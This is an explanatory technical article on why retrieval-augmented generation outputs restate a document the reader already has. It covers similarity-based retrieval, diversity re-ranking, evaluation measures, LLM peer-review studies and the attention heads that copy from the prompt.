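# Why retrieval-augmented generation restates existing text instead of adding information, and how to measure it

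## What restatement is and where it occurs in retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write its output. The best-known use of RAG is answering questions about material that may not have been in the model's training data, such as a company's files or last week's news. Other RAG systems are meant for a reader who already has a document, such as a news article, and wants to learn something relevant that it lacks. These systems can fail by repeating the document's content in other words, which teaches the reader nothing new even if each sentence is accurate and cites a source.

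The target document is the document the reader already has. A restatement is a claim in the output that the target document already makes or implies, even if the wording differs.

### From target document to output

Before any search, software splits the collection into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents its meaning. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system then usually computes an embedding for the query, finds the chunks whose embeddings lie closest, re-ranks them, and trims the set to fit the amount of text the model can accept. *Covering the Unseen* (2026) gives typical sizes of 200 candidate chunks narrowed to five. The chunks that remain, called the retrieved passages, go into the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes.

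When the task is to add to a target document, the search query has to come from that document. The query can be the whole text, the title alone, or questions that a language model writes about the document. The document usually goes into the prompt as well, because the model needs its text to write about it.

The mathematics of the original design makes this double role visible. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, wrote $x$ for the input, $z$ for a passage and $y$ for the output. One version of their model computes

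$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

where the sum runs over the top-ranked passages. The term $p(z \mid x)$ comes from the search step and grows with the similarity between the embeddings of $x$ and $z$. The term $p(y \mid x, z)$ comes from the language model, which reads $x$ and $z$ joined end to end. So the input shapes the output twice. With a ten-word question that is harmless, since nobody would take the question for its own answer. With an 800-word article as $x$, the article directs the search toward text that resembles it and then sits in the prompt as material to write from. Lewis and colleagues did not test that case. Their inputs were short questions, single claims to check against Wikipedia, and names for which the system had to compose a Jeopardy clue.

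### Tasks that call for repetition and tasks that do not

Users often want a system to repeat what a text says. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) defines a summary as a document that takes all its substantive content from other documents and is more concise than they are. An answer drawn from a given document also takes its content from that document. Two of the systems that Barnett and colleagues built took questions like "What are the key points covered in this paper?" and "What were the topics covered in week 6?" A tutoring system that answered the week 6 question with material from outside the course would not be working correctly.

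Much of ordinary RAG is close to summarising. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) points out that answering a question from retrieved documents has nearly the same structure as summarising several documents following an instruction. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) describes current systems as replacing the list of links on a search page with a summary that refers to the sources.

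An enrichment task, by contrast, aims to give the reader of a target document relevant information that the document lacks. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction early in *Automatic Article Commenting*, which deals with programs that write comments under news stories. A summary should cover the article's main ideas, whereas a comment need not and often should add information that the article does not contain. Their annotators graded human comments from 1 to 5, and the description of the top grade included "new yet relevant viewpoints". This comes close to measuring the opposite of restatement, but the top grade also required rich content and deep insight, so the scores do not isolate newness.

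Providing background to a news article is the clearest example of an enrichment task, and it predates RAG. TREC, a series of shared tests in which research teams run their search systems on the same data, set a version of it in 2018. *TREC 2018 News Track Overview* (Soboroff, Huang and Harman, 2018) describes how systems took an article that someone was reading and searched some 600,000 *Washington Post* pieces for what that person should read next for context. The systems returned only links. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes a later TREC task in which systems write a short report for the article's reader instead.

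Readers of explanatory notes sometimes want new information and sometimes want restatement. Vasicek, Byun and Seppi (2026), in *Stepping into the Margins*, interviewed 13 readers about footnotes that an AI system might write on demand. Many of the requests need outside text: a definition that fits geology rather than general physics, the real event behind a scene in a novel, a warning that the Supreme Court may soon decide a related case. Vasicek and colleagues suggest RAG for some of these. But readers also asked for recaps of the story so far, short biographies of characters and plainer wordings of difficult passages, all of which a system can write from the book alone. The same tool may therefore need to add information on one page and summarise on the next, so evaluators have to know which the reader wanted before they can call a note a failure.

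Comments on a research paper are another case. An author has no use for an accurate summary of their own work, beyond the customary opening paragraph of a review. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) likens supplying review-writing systems with outside knowledge to RAG. In one case, this means retrieving related literature and comparing it with the paper's contributions to judge their novelty. *ReviewGrounder* (2026), a system that revises draft reviews, explicitly instructs its model to use such literature to clarify where the paper stands in its field, propose missing comparisons and raise specific questions.

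### What an output can repeat

Restatement here means repeating the target document. An output can also repeat the retrieved passages or things the reader already knows, but that does not count as restatement.

A RAG system is meant to repeat what its retrieved passages say. For example, a reader may have an article about a purchase of buses, and the search may find a report that the manufacturer once recalled a model. A faithful summary of that report gives the reader added information, meaning a claim that is absent from the target document (here, the article), supported by a source, and relevant to the reader's need. A system can therefore do the enrichment task well just by summarising its retrieved passages.

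Knowing where a sentence came from is not enough to tell whether it is restatement, because a retrieved passage may itself repeat the target document. Soboroff and colleagues found many near-duplicates in the *Post* collection and had not decided how to treat them. A faithful summary of a near-duplicate is restatement, even though its citation points to another article, so someone has to compare the sentence with the target document.

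A target document is a fixed text that two people can check separately, so it is easier to apply as a standard than the reader's own knowledge, though the reader's knowledge would in some ways be better. Summarisation researchers have long distinguished an original summary, which includes everything important, from an update summary, which includes only what the reader does not already know. Mayfield and colleagues include a "Background" field in their report requests for known material that the report can leave out. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, paired eleven of their fifty problem statements with two different requesters each. The background in their sample request describes an archaeologist leading an expedition in South America, so whoever scores the report must guess what such a person knows.

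The drawback of that convenience is that an expert may already know every piece of "added" information in an output. A claim from the target document can also be new to a reader who has forgotten it. One of the readers Vasicek and colleagues interviewed wanted recaps for this reason, after putting a book down for a while and forgetting parts of it.

Generated text can also repeat the request. Under Mayfield and colleagues' scoring scheme, sentences that only reflect the problem statement neither gain nor lose credit. Their worked example is a report on two films' box-office records. Five of its sixteen sentences neither have nor need a citation, including the opening remark that both films are among the highest-grossing in history, and the report still gets full marks for precision.

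### Three tests for a claim

The first step in sorting an output is to split it into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check as single facts. "The council voted 7 to 4 to buy twelve buses" contains at least two, the vote tally and the number of buses. Three questions then apply to each claim, in order.

If the target document already makes or implies a claim, the claim is restatement and needs no further sorting. "Implies" here means entails: if the document is true, the claim must be true.

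*Does a source support it?* A claim that no text supplied to the model supports is a hallucination, and this holds even if the claim happens to be true. True ones do occur. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their model answered 11.8% correctly among those where no retrieved document contained the answer. (Barnett and colleagues use "hallucination" differently, for a response that looks right but is incorrect.)

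*Is it relevant to this reader's need?* Sharing a topic with the target document does not settle this, as the 2018 TREC organisers found. Their assessors at first considered only articles relevant to a broader search topic, such as protecting Earth from asteroids. One target article under that topic reported that Europe would send a rover to Mars but would not pay for asteroid protection. A story confirming that an earlier European lander had crashed on Mars was off topic but valuable background. Staff later reviewed 2,155 articles that assessors had set aside as off topic and found 360 with at least some useful background. They also graded usefulness from 0 to 4, so the yes or no used below is a simplification.

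In an invented example, a news article reports that the council of Eastmere voted 7 to 4 to buy twelve electric buses from the company Volder for £9 million, with delivery in spring. A reader asks two systems for background, and each returns ten atomic claims.

All ten claims in output A are in the article. Some are close copies, while others are harder to recognise. For example, "the decision was not unanimous" follows from the article's vote tally, and "each bus costs about £750,000" comes from dividing one of its figures by another.

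Output B takes four claims from the article and five from retrieved passages. Three of those five matter to someone weighing up the purchase: Volder recalled an earlier model over battery faults, a neighbouring town's Volder buses lost a third of their range in winter, and the councillor who proposed the deal used to work for the company. The other two are that Volder has its headquarters in a former mill and that it also makes fire engines. Nothing in the prompt supports the tenth claim, that the national government will refund half the price.

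| Kind of claim | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| In the target document (restatement) | 10 | 4 |
| New, with a source, relevant (added information) | 0 | 3 |
| New, with a source, not relevant | 0 | 2 |
| New, with no support (hallucination) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

Faithfulness is the share of an output's claims that the supplied text supports. Output A scores 10 out of 10 on this measure and output B scores 9, although B adds three pieces of information and A adds none.

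The four restated claims in output B are not necessarily a flaw, because the reader has to know which purchase the recall affects. Similarly, *ReviewGrounder* requires every major criticism to cite a section, a table or a short quotation from the paper under review. Some restatement connects new material to the old, but the problem with output A is that it contains no new material.

The definition fits less well when a useful comment comes from close reading. A reviewer who notices that a paper's table contradicts its abstract has used only the paper. Strictly, pointing this out is restatement because the paper implies the contradiction, but the comment is still useful to the author. The three tests suit tasks that require outside facts, but they would undercount useful comments in peer review.

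### The seven failure points of 2024

Barnett and colleagues compiled an early list of seven failure points in RAG, based on three systems they built: one for searching research papers, one for tutoring students, and one that answered 1,000 biomedical questions from 4,017 documents.

1. Missing content: the documents do not contain the answer, and the system may respond anyway.
2. Missed top-ranked documents: a document contains the answer but ranks too low to reach the next step.
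3. Not in context: the system retrieves the right document but drops it while trimming the set for the prompt.
4. Not extracted: the answer is in the prompt and the model fails to pick it out, typically because of noise or contradictions.
5. Wrong format: the model ignores an instruction to produce, for instance, a table.
6. Incorrect specificity: the answer is too general or too specific for the user's need.
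7. Incomplete: the answer leaves out information that was in the prompt.

The list does not include restatement. Its entries concern whether the system finds and delivers the answer to a question, and none concerns a document that the user has already read. The closest entry is incorrect specificity, which refers to what the user needs but concerns how detailed an answer is.

Several entries could still cause restatement. The model may restate the article if the collection holds nothing about Volder's recall, the recall story ranks too low, the trimming step drops it, or the model fails to extract it. This is an inference from the definitions, since Barnett and colleagues did not study an enrichment task.

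Other error lists followed, including one in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), which comes with hand-labelled errors. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) covers systems that reason and search in several steps. It sorts their failures into format, reasoning, retriever and search errors, and also takes a correct answer as the standard. In *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques*, Igbekele and Daramola (2026) drew on 40 papers to build a framework for judging a RAG system's trustworthiness by its correctness, comprehensiveness, faithfulness and relevance. They define relevance as how well the answer satisfies the user's query, so output A could score lower on relevance if the query asked for something new. None of the four criteria requires comparing the answer with a document the reader already has.

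## How retrieval returns passages that repeat the target document

If every retrieved passage repeats the target document, the model has no new information to use, and any claim it writes will be either restatement or hallucination. A search that uses a document as its query can easily return only such passages, because it ranks passages by how closely they resemble the query. Nobody appears to have counted how often this happens in enrichment tasks, so the evidence comes from the related tasks of answering short questions, writing long reports and linking news articles to background reading.

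### Turning an article into a query

The simplest query is the whole article. Deshmukh and Sethi (2020) tried this in *IR-BERT* on the 2018 TREC news data with BM25, a standard function that ranks documents by the query words they contain. This query scored 0.325 on nDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the first five results with the best possible five. Weighting the title 0.7 and the body 0.3 raised the score to 0.409.

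They also tried weighting single words. Each word $i$ gets a score $s_i$ that is high if the word is frequent in the article and rare in the collection. With $n$ keywords, the query repeats word $i$ about $n \cdot s_i / \sum_j s_j$ times. This did slightly worse, at 0.394. Their best system, at 0.420, searched by keyword and then re-ranked the results by how similar their embeddings were to the query's.

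All of these methods emphasise what is distinctive about the article. For the invented story about Eastmere's electric buses, the distinctive words would be "Eastmere" and "Volder", and the title would mention the purchase. Other reports of the same vote share those words, but useful background may not. Deshmukh and Sethi give the example of an article titled "In Russia, political engagement is blossoming online". Its query would probably contain "Russia" and "online", while the background a reader needs might be about Facebook or Twitter.

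Another option is to search with questions about the article. The DRAGUN track at TREC has a separate task for writing such questions. A question like "Has Volder ever recalled a bus?" directs the search toward information the article lacks, but the system must first identify what might be missing.

### Why near-copies rank first

Embedding search usually compares a query vector $q$ with a passage vector $d$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

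$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths keeps length from affecting the cosine. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, standing for the council's vote, Volder's buses and product faults. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and none has such a clear meaning.) The Eastmere article covers the first two subjects and gets the vector (4, 3, 0).

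| Passage | Vector | Cosine with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Syndicated copy with a new headline | (4, 3, 0) | 1.00 |
| Another newspaper's report of the vote | (12, 5, 0) | 0.97 |
| Volder's recall of an earlier model | (0, 3, 4) | 0.36 |
| A toaster recall | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |

If the prompt has room for two passages, the model gets two accounts of a vote that the reader already knows about. The other newspaper may have a detail or two that the article lacks, but the recall story, which would help the reader most, is left out. It scores low partly because of its new content. Its third number, the 4 for product faults, adds nothing to the numerator of the cosine but increases the denominator by making the vector longer. Without that number, the cosine would rise from 0.36 to 0.60.

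Large collections contain many duplicates. Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, cite a finding that more than 17% of the documents in one TREC collection of government web pages were essentially duplicates of others. Soboroff and colleagues explain that the *Washington Post* collection has duplicates because the newspaper sometimes republishes an article.

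*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) shows a related weakness in real embedding models. It compared the models' scores for pairs of passages that differed in one respect, using 250 questions per test. The models gave higher scores to passages that were short, repeated the name in the question, spelled it the same way or mentioned it early. In the hardest test, one passage had these features but no answer, and the other had the answer in the middle of unrelated text. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first passage named the game three times and said it received mixed reviews. Even the best models scored the passage with the answer higher in less than 10% of cases.

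Those queries were short questions, but the same biases would probably favour other reports of an event, which tend to repeat the target article's names in the same spelling and near the top. Rewriting the query may help. *Masking or Mitigating?*, by Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, tested five rewriting methods and found that a simple rewrite by a language model reduced these biases by 54% overall, but failed when several biases acted together.

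### Why scoring passages one at a time misses repetition

The cosine depends on the query and a single passage, so a second copy of a story scores as high as the first. The probability ranking principle, the theory behind ranked search, has the same limitation. It holds that a system serves its user best by listing documents in order of their probability of being relevant. The proof assumes that the relevance of one document does not depend on the others, as the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' lecture slides *Novelty & Diversity* (2014) point out. That assumption is false for a reader who has just read the first copy.

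Common measures of search quality make the same assumption. Clarke and colleagues note that a system can score well on them by returning identical versions of one relevant document, and that tuning a system on such measures may therefore give poor results. They proposed a measure called α-nDCG, which lowers the credit for repeated facts. Assessors first list the facts that a searcher might want. The passage at rank $r$ then earns

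$$g(r)=\sum_i I_{i,r}\,(1-\alpha)^{c_{i,r-1}}$$

where $I_{i,r}$ is 1 if the passage contains fact $i$ and 0 if not, and $c_{i,r-1}$ is the number of higher-ranked passages that contain the same fact. With α set to 0.5, a fact earns 1 point the first time, a half the second time and a quarter the third. The final score discounts lower ranks and divides by the total for the best possible order, $g^*$:

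$$\alpha\text{-nDCG}=\frac{\sum_r g(r)/\log(r+1)}{\sum_r g^{*}(r)/\log(r+1)}$$

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the idea with six questions about a cruise company and ten newspaper articles returned by a search for "Norwegian Cruise Lines (NCL)". When the articles are ranked by how many questions each answers, the only one that names the company's private island comes sixth. It moves up to third if repeated answers count for less.

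In an enrichment task, this measure would reward passages that repeat the target document, because it only discounts facts that appear in higher-ranked passages. A syndicated copy of the Eastmere article at rank 1 would earn full credit for every fact in it. To prevent this, evaluators would have to leave the target document's facts off the list.

### Penalising similarity to the target

The best-known way to avoid repetition during the search itself is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced. It picks passages one by one. Given the query $Q$, the ranked candidates $R$ and the set $S$ of passages already chosen, the next choice is

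$$\arg\max_{D_i\in R\setminus S}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}_1(D_i,Q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{D_j\in S}\mathrm{Sim}_2(D_i,D_j)\Big]$$

The first term rewards similarity to the query, and the second penalises similarity to the closest passage already chosen. The two terms can use the same similarity measure. At λ = 1 the result is the ordinary ranking, and lower values put more weight on variety. Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting a search at about 0.3 to survey a subject, then refining the query and moving to about 0.7 to focus. In their pilot study, four of five undergraduates chose MMR over the standard ranking for a search task.

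Standard MMR still picks a near-copy of the target first, because $S$ starts out empty and nothing counts against it. Later choices then lose points for resembling that copy, which limits the waste. But an enrichment task can avoid even the first copy by treating the target document $T$ as already chosen:

$$\arg\max_{D_i\in R\setminus S}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}_1(D_i,Q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{D_j\in S\cup\{T\}}\mathrm{Sim}_2(D_i,D_j)\Big]$$

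This works only if the query differs from the target. If $Q$ and $T$ are the same text and both measures are the cosine, the score for the first choice reduces to $(2\lambda-1)\cos(D_i,T)$. The near-copies then still rank first when $\lambda$ is above 0.5, while any value below 0.5 reverses the order and puts the toaster recall first.

Suppose instead that the system searches with the question "What should residents know about the new Volder buses?", and that its vector is (3, 4, 0). The first choice now depends on λ:

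| Passage | Cosine with the question | Score at λ = 0.7 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syndicated copy | 0.96 | 0.37 | −0.02 | −0.41 |
| Other newspaper's report | 0.86 | 0.31 | −0.05 | −0.42 |
| Volder's recall | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Toaster recall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a setting of 0.7, the system picks the syndicated copy, and at 0.5 it picks Volder's recall. At 0.3 it picks the toaster story, which is entirely new to the reader but has nothing to do with buses. If the system made a second pick at 0.5, it would choose the syndicated copy, because the toaster story is now penalized for resembling Volder's recall. A system that always retrieves a fixed number of passages can therefore still return copies.

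Similarity is also an imprecise measure of repetition. If another paper printed the same story but gave the price as £19 million instead of £9 million, the embedding of its version would hardly differ from the target's. The penalty would remove that version, although a reader would want to know about the discrepancy.

In *OptiSet*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) choose passages as a set instead of penalizing similarity. A language model splits the question into sub-questions, lists the information needed to answer them, and picks passages that together supply it. It then reviews its selection and removes redundant passages. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, a model trained to select this way led to correct answers 38.8% of the time with an average of 2.3 passages, compared with 33.2% when using the top three passages. To add information to a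 target document, the list would have to contain what that document leaves out, which Jiang and colleagues did not try.

### The cost of variety in long reports

In *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025) measured how MMR affects the passages retrieved for a long report. Their test, CRUX, starts from human-written summaries, each covering several news articles on one subject. A language model turns each summary into a broad request and a list of sub-questions that the summary answers. The system must then find the relevant passages among about 500,000. Coverage is the share of sub-questions that at least one retrieved passage answers, as judged by an LLM.

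On the 50 requests from one of the two sources, the passages retrieved by embedding search alone had 52.1% coverage. Re-ranking them with MMR cut this to 42.7%, and coverage in the finished reports fell from 41.7% to 33.8%. With BM25, MMR raised passage coverage slightly, from 44.4% to 45.6%. The 100 requests from the other source showed the same pattern, with a smaller loss for embedding search. MMR's penalty on similarity can therefore remove more useful passages than redundant ones, and it did the most harm where the initial ranking was better.

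Ju and colleagues also gave the model a compact set of passages that together answered every sub-question, but its reports covered only 64.6% of the sub-questions. Coverage was 44.6% with the best ordinary search and 26.7% with no passages. Better retrieval would therefore help a great deal, but the model also leaves out much of what it receives.

In a second study, *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Martin and colleagues tested whether the coverage of the retrieved passages predicts the coverage of the report. They combined 15 search set-ups with four ways of writing from the results, which ranged from a single search to repeated rounds of searching to fill gaps. For 19 detailed report requests, they compared scores for the retrieved documents with the share of expected facts that each report stated and correctly cited. With a single search, the correlation was 0.56 for α-nDCG and 0.14 for a standard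 relevance score. For a set of shorter questions, the gap was much smaller, at 0.44 against 0.35, possibly because one good document can often answer a short question.

The advantage of α-nDCG disappeared when Samuel and colleagues averaged each search set-up's scores over all the report requests, with correlations of 0.81 for α-nDCG and 0.85 for relevance. A developer choosing a search engine might do equally well with either measure, but coverage is the better measure for finding out why a particular report is thin. The averaged correlation for α-nDCG dropped to 0.29 with repeated rounds of searching, because the model could adapt its later queries to the search engine, but this did not make the reports cover more facts.

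Both studies give passages credit for facts that a report should contain, but neither uses a target document. A passage that covers ten of these facts gets the same score regardless of how many the reader already knows.

### Varied documents and short answers

Language models might benefit from repetition in a way human readers do not, for example if a second statement of a fact made the model more likely to use it. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, using invented facts so that the models could not answer from memory. They used 1,500 documents about 100 fictional events, written as news, social media posts, corporate texts, encyclopedia entries and blogs. For each of 1,900 questions, they had one document in each genre from which a strong model could answer it.

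Four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters then received up to five documents from one of three sets. The duplicate set held exact copies of one document, the paraphrased set held a language model's rewordings of it, and the diverse set held documents from different genres. The models gave short answers, which an LLM judge compared with the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

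| Documents in the prompt | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| One | 53.2 | 69.6 | 72.6 | 68.9 |
| Five copies | 52.5 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 68.2 |
| Five paraphrases | 56.7 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 67.7 |
| Five genres | 77.2 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 80.1 |

Copies and paraphrases made little difference to correctness. Compared with five copies, five different documents raised it by 17% for the largest model and 47% for the smallest, or by 12 to 25 percentage points.

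The extra documents may help only because they put the answer in plainer words. To check, Ross and colleagues removed every document that contained the answer's wording or something close to it, which left 252 questions. On these, the 8B model got 41.7% right with one document, 42.9% with five copies and 64.7% with five genres. They conclude that the gain comes from the variety of genres itself.

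Much of the gain from using five genres could come simply from having at least one easy document in the prompt. In the paper's own figures, the four models answered 70% to 85% of questions correctly with a single encyclopedia entry, but only 37% to 62% with a single social media post. The five-genre set always includes an encyclopedia entry, while five copies of a social media post include nothing easier to use. This comparison is rough because the single-genre figures come from a somewhat different set of questions.

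The experiment tests short answers, not enrichment. Every document contained the answer, so a model could succeed by repeating it. The result is still relevant to enrichment because the extra copies took up four of the five places in the prompt and brought almost no benefit, even on a task that calls for repetition.

### What counts as a useful background article

In news background linking, the reader does have a target document. NIST's *2018 News Track* (2019), a page from the US standards institute that runs TREC, lists what each grade of usefulness means and how many points it is worth:

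| Grade | What the linked article provides | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no useful background | 0 |
| 1 | Some useful background that helps the reader understand the broader story | 2 |
| 2 | Significantly useful background | 4 |
| 3 | Essential useful background | 8 |
| 4 | Critical context, so the article must appear in the sidebar | 16 |

Before any discount for rank, one article with the top grade counts as much as eight with the lowest passing grade. A system therefore scores higher for finding a single crucial article than for finding several mildly helpful ones. Background articles can also be newer than the target, since the reader may read the target long after it was published.

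Soboroff and colleagues asked *Post* journalists how they choose links and heard three common rules: no wire service stories, no opinion pieces, and a varied list. The first two were easy to apply, but the third was harder, and the organisers wrote that they did not yet have a good understanding of diversity in this setting. None of the rules or grades covers articles that repeat the target. An assessor could reasonably give a near-copy a 0 because it adds no background, but the instructions don't require this. Assessors also grade each article separately, so two copies of an excellent background piece could each earn 16 points. NIST's *2019 News Track* (2020) includes a list of near-duplicate clusters among the following year's data, which researchers can use to find such copies.

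Deshmukh and Sethi proposed scoring the variety of a list of retrieved articles by the average difference in wording between them. Their five methods scored almost the same, between 0.907 and 0.921. The score compares the retrieved articles only with one another, so five differently worded reports of the target event could score well.

A related task is to find articles about other events. *Supporting Search Engines with Knowledge and Context* (Voskarides, 2021) considered a journalist who has a partly written story and wants to connect it to an earlier event. Leading methods for matching words and meanings were not sufficient, and they worked better when combined with a ranking of articles from newest to oldest. An article's date doesn't indicate how closely it resembles the story, so similarity probably misses part of what makes an article useful as context.

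## Why language models repeat the text in their prompt

Even when a search finds useful passages, the model may still write an output that only repeats the target document. Research on other tasks suggests several causes, with evidence of different strengths. A cause is demonstrated if an experiment added or removed it and copying changed as a result, supported if related findings favour it, and conjectured if it rests on reasoning alone. No experiment appears to have demonstrated any cause in an enrichment task.

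### Reviews written without a search

Peer review helps separate repetition caused by the model from repetition caused by retrieval, because a model can review a paper from its text alone. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had five models review 1,683 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. They compared these reviews with 6,495 reviews by human experts. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, and they used the same headings as the human reviewers, including summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions.

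Software then counted the scientific terms in each part, such as names of methods, tasks and metrics. The table gives the average counts for ICLR 2025 papers, grouped by the scores human reviewers gave them.

| Papers | Strengths, human | Strengths, GPT-4o | Weaknesses, human | Weaknesses, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.04 | 6.99 | 9.12 | 3.70 |
| Borderline | 4.46 | 7.29 | 11.20 | 3.87 |
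| Weak | 3.47 | 7.28 | 13.68 | 3.91 |

In reviews of good papers, GPT-4o used 15.74% more terms than human reviewers to describe strengths and 59.42% fewer to describe weaknesses. Human reviewers used 50% more terms to describe weaknesses in weak papers than in good ones, while GPT-4o used only 5.7% more. Li and colleagues found similar trends for the other models, although some occasionally used more terms than the humans did for weaknesses.

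Another of their measures, the number of terms absent from the paper divided by the number present, comes closer to measuring restatement. In the summaries, this ratio was between 38% and 48% for humans, depending on the conference and year, and between 23% and 27% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore kept closer to the paper's vocabulary, but a summary should do that. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of new claims, since a reviewer can raise a new objection using only the paper's terms.

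For weaknesses, the same ratio was 98% for GPT-4o and 69% for humans in one set of papers, so GPT-4o's criticisms were thin but did not simply echo the paper. The study supports the view that models can describe a document much more fully than they criticise it, even without search, but it did not count restated claims.

Newer models criticise more readily. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) had Gemma 3 27B review 11,560 papers from ICLR 2025. Its reviews listed about 13 separate weaknesses on average, compared with about 7 in a human review. On average, 38% of Gemma's criticisms concerned matters such as a paper's concepts, contribution or significance, compared with 45% of the human reviewers' criticisms. A larger share of Gemma's concerned procedure.

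Comments on novelty are especially relevant because a reviewer must know other work to judge whether a paper is new. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude models from Opus 4.7 on commented on novelty in 46% to 83% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6 and 0% to 21% for GPT and Gemini models. The Gemini 4 models were stronger at reporting mathematical or technical errors, which they did in 33% to 62% of reviews.

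In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human reviewers still criticised novelty more heavily than the models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that models and humans shared several main criticisms but weighted them differently. Models often objected to weak comparisons with existing methods, and humans to missing analysis of computing costs. So not every later model criticises as sparsely as GPT-4o. But a review can question a paper's novelty without naming any earlier work, so these rates do not measure how much information a review adds.

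### Circuits that copy

Language models contain parts that copy text from the prompt. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their attention heads are small components that carry information forward from earlier tokens.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest copying component, the induction head. If the current token appeared earlier in the text, the head finds the token that followed it there and makes that token more likely to come next. Suppose the article about Eastmere's buses contains the phrase "from Volder for £9 million". Once the model has written "Volder", an induction head can make "for" more likely. If the model then writes "for", the head can make the next token more likely, and so on through the phrase.

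*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small models it examined. Switching off a model's strongest induction head made the model worse at completing repeated text, but switching off a different component in the same layer, which processes each token separately, did at least as much damage. Induction heads therefore help cause copying, but other components contribute too.

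Models often paraphrase the text they restate, which word-by-word copying cannot explain. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that other induction heads copy a word's meaning. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on lists of words. When they turned off the token-copying heads, the models failed to repeat nonsense but could still translate. Turning off the meaning-copying heads made the models worse at translating and giving synonyms, but they could still repeat nonsense. The results were less clear for one of the four models.

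Feucht and colleagues also prompted Llama 2 7B to repeat a sentence exactly with 32 of its token-copying heads turned off. It paraphrased the sentence instead, leaving out "not without pleasure" and moving other phrases around. Under the same conditions, Llama 3 8B turned a short Python loop into an equivalent single line. These are individual examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the models paraphrased.

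Retrieval heads copy from text that is already in the prompt and, despite their name, play no part in the search step. Researchers find them by hiding a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asking the model for it. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a head as retrieving at a given step if the token it weights most heavily is in the hidden sentence and is also the next token the model writes.

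In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads met this test at each step, and 238 met it at some point. Lin and colleagues switched off the heads that were active at each step, and accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number switched off approached 20. Switching off the same number of random heads, or of the heads that retrieve most often on average, reduced accuracy much less. The test only detects exact copying, and *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it may miss heads involved in paraphrase.

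These experiments show that particular components cause copying, though only in fairly small models and mostly on artificial tests. The same components may cause restatement in enrichment tasks, but this is a conjecture. A model also needs them to use its retrieved passages. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads turned off. On prompts of 128,000 tokens, its score for writing with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25. Suppressing these heads to prevent restatement could therefore also stop the model from reporting Volder's recall.

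### The pull of words in the prompt

A word in the prompt can become more likely even without a repeated phrase to set off copying. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, showed this by putting a sentence or a single word before a question. They measured the effect on a token $t$ as

$$\Delta_t=\mathrm{logit}(t\mid\text{added text})-\mathrm{logit}(t\mid\text{no added text})$$

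where the logit is the model's raw score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. An increase of $\Delta_t$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^{\Delta_t}$ if the other scores stay the same.

Tokens from the added text became more probable in all five models, even when the text was irrelevant. For example, "Promotion" became a more likely answer to a question about the colour of mangoes after it appeared in the prompt. The probabilities usually started very low and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. Niu and colleagues linked the effect to 3% to 10% of the attention heads, and switching off those heads largely removed it.

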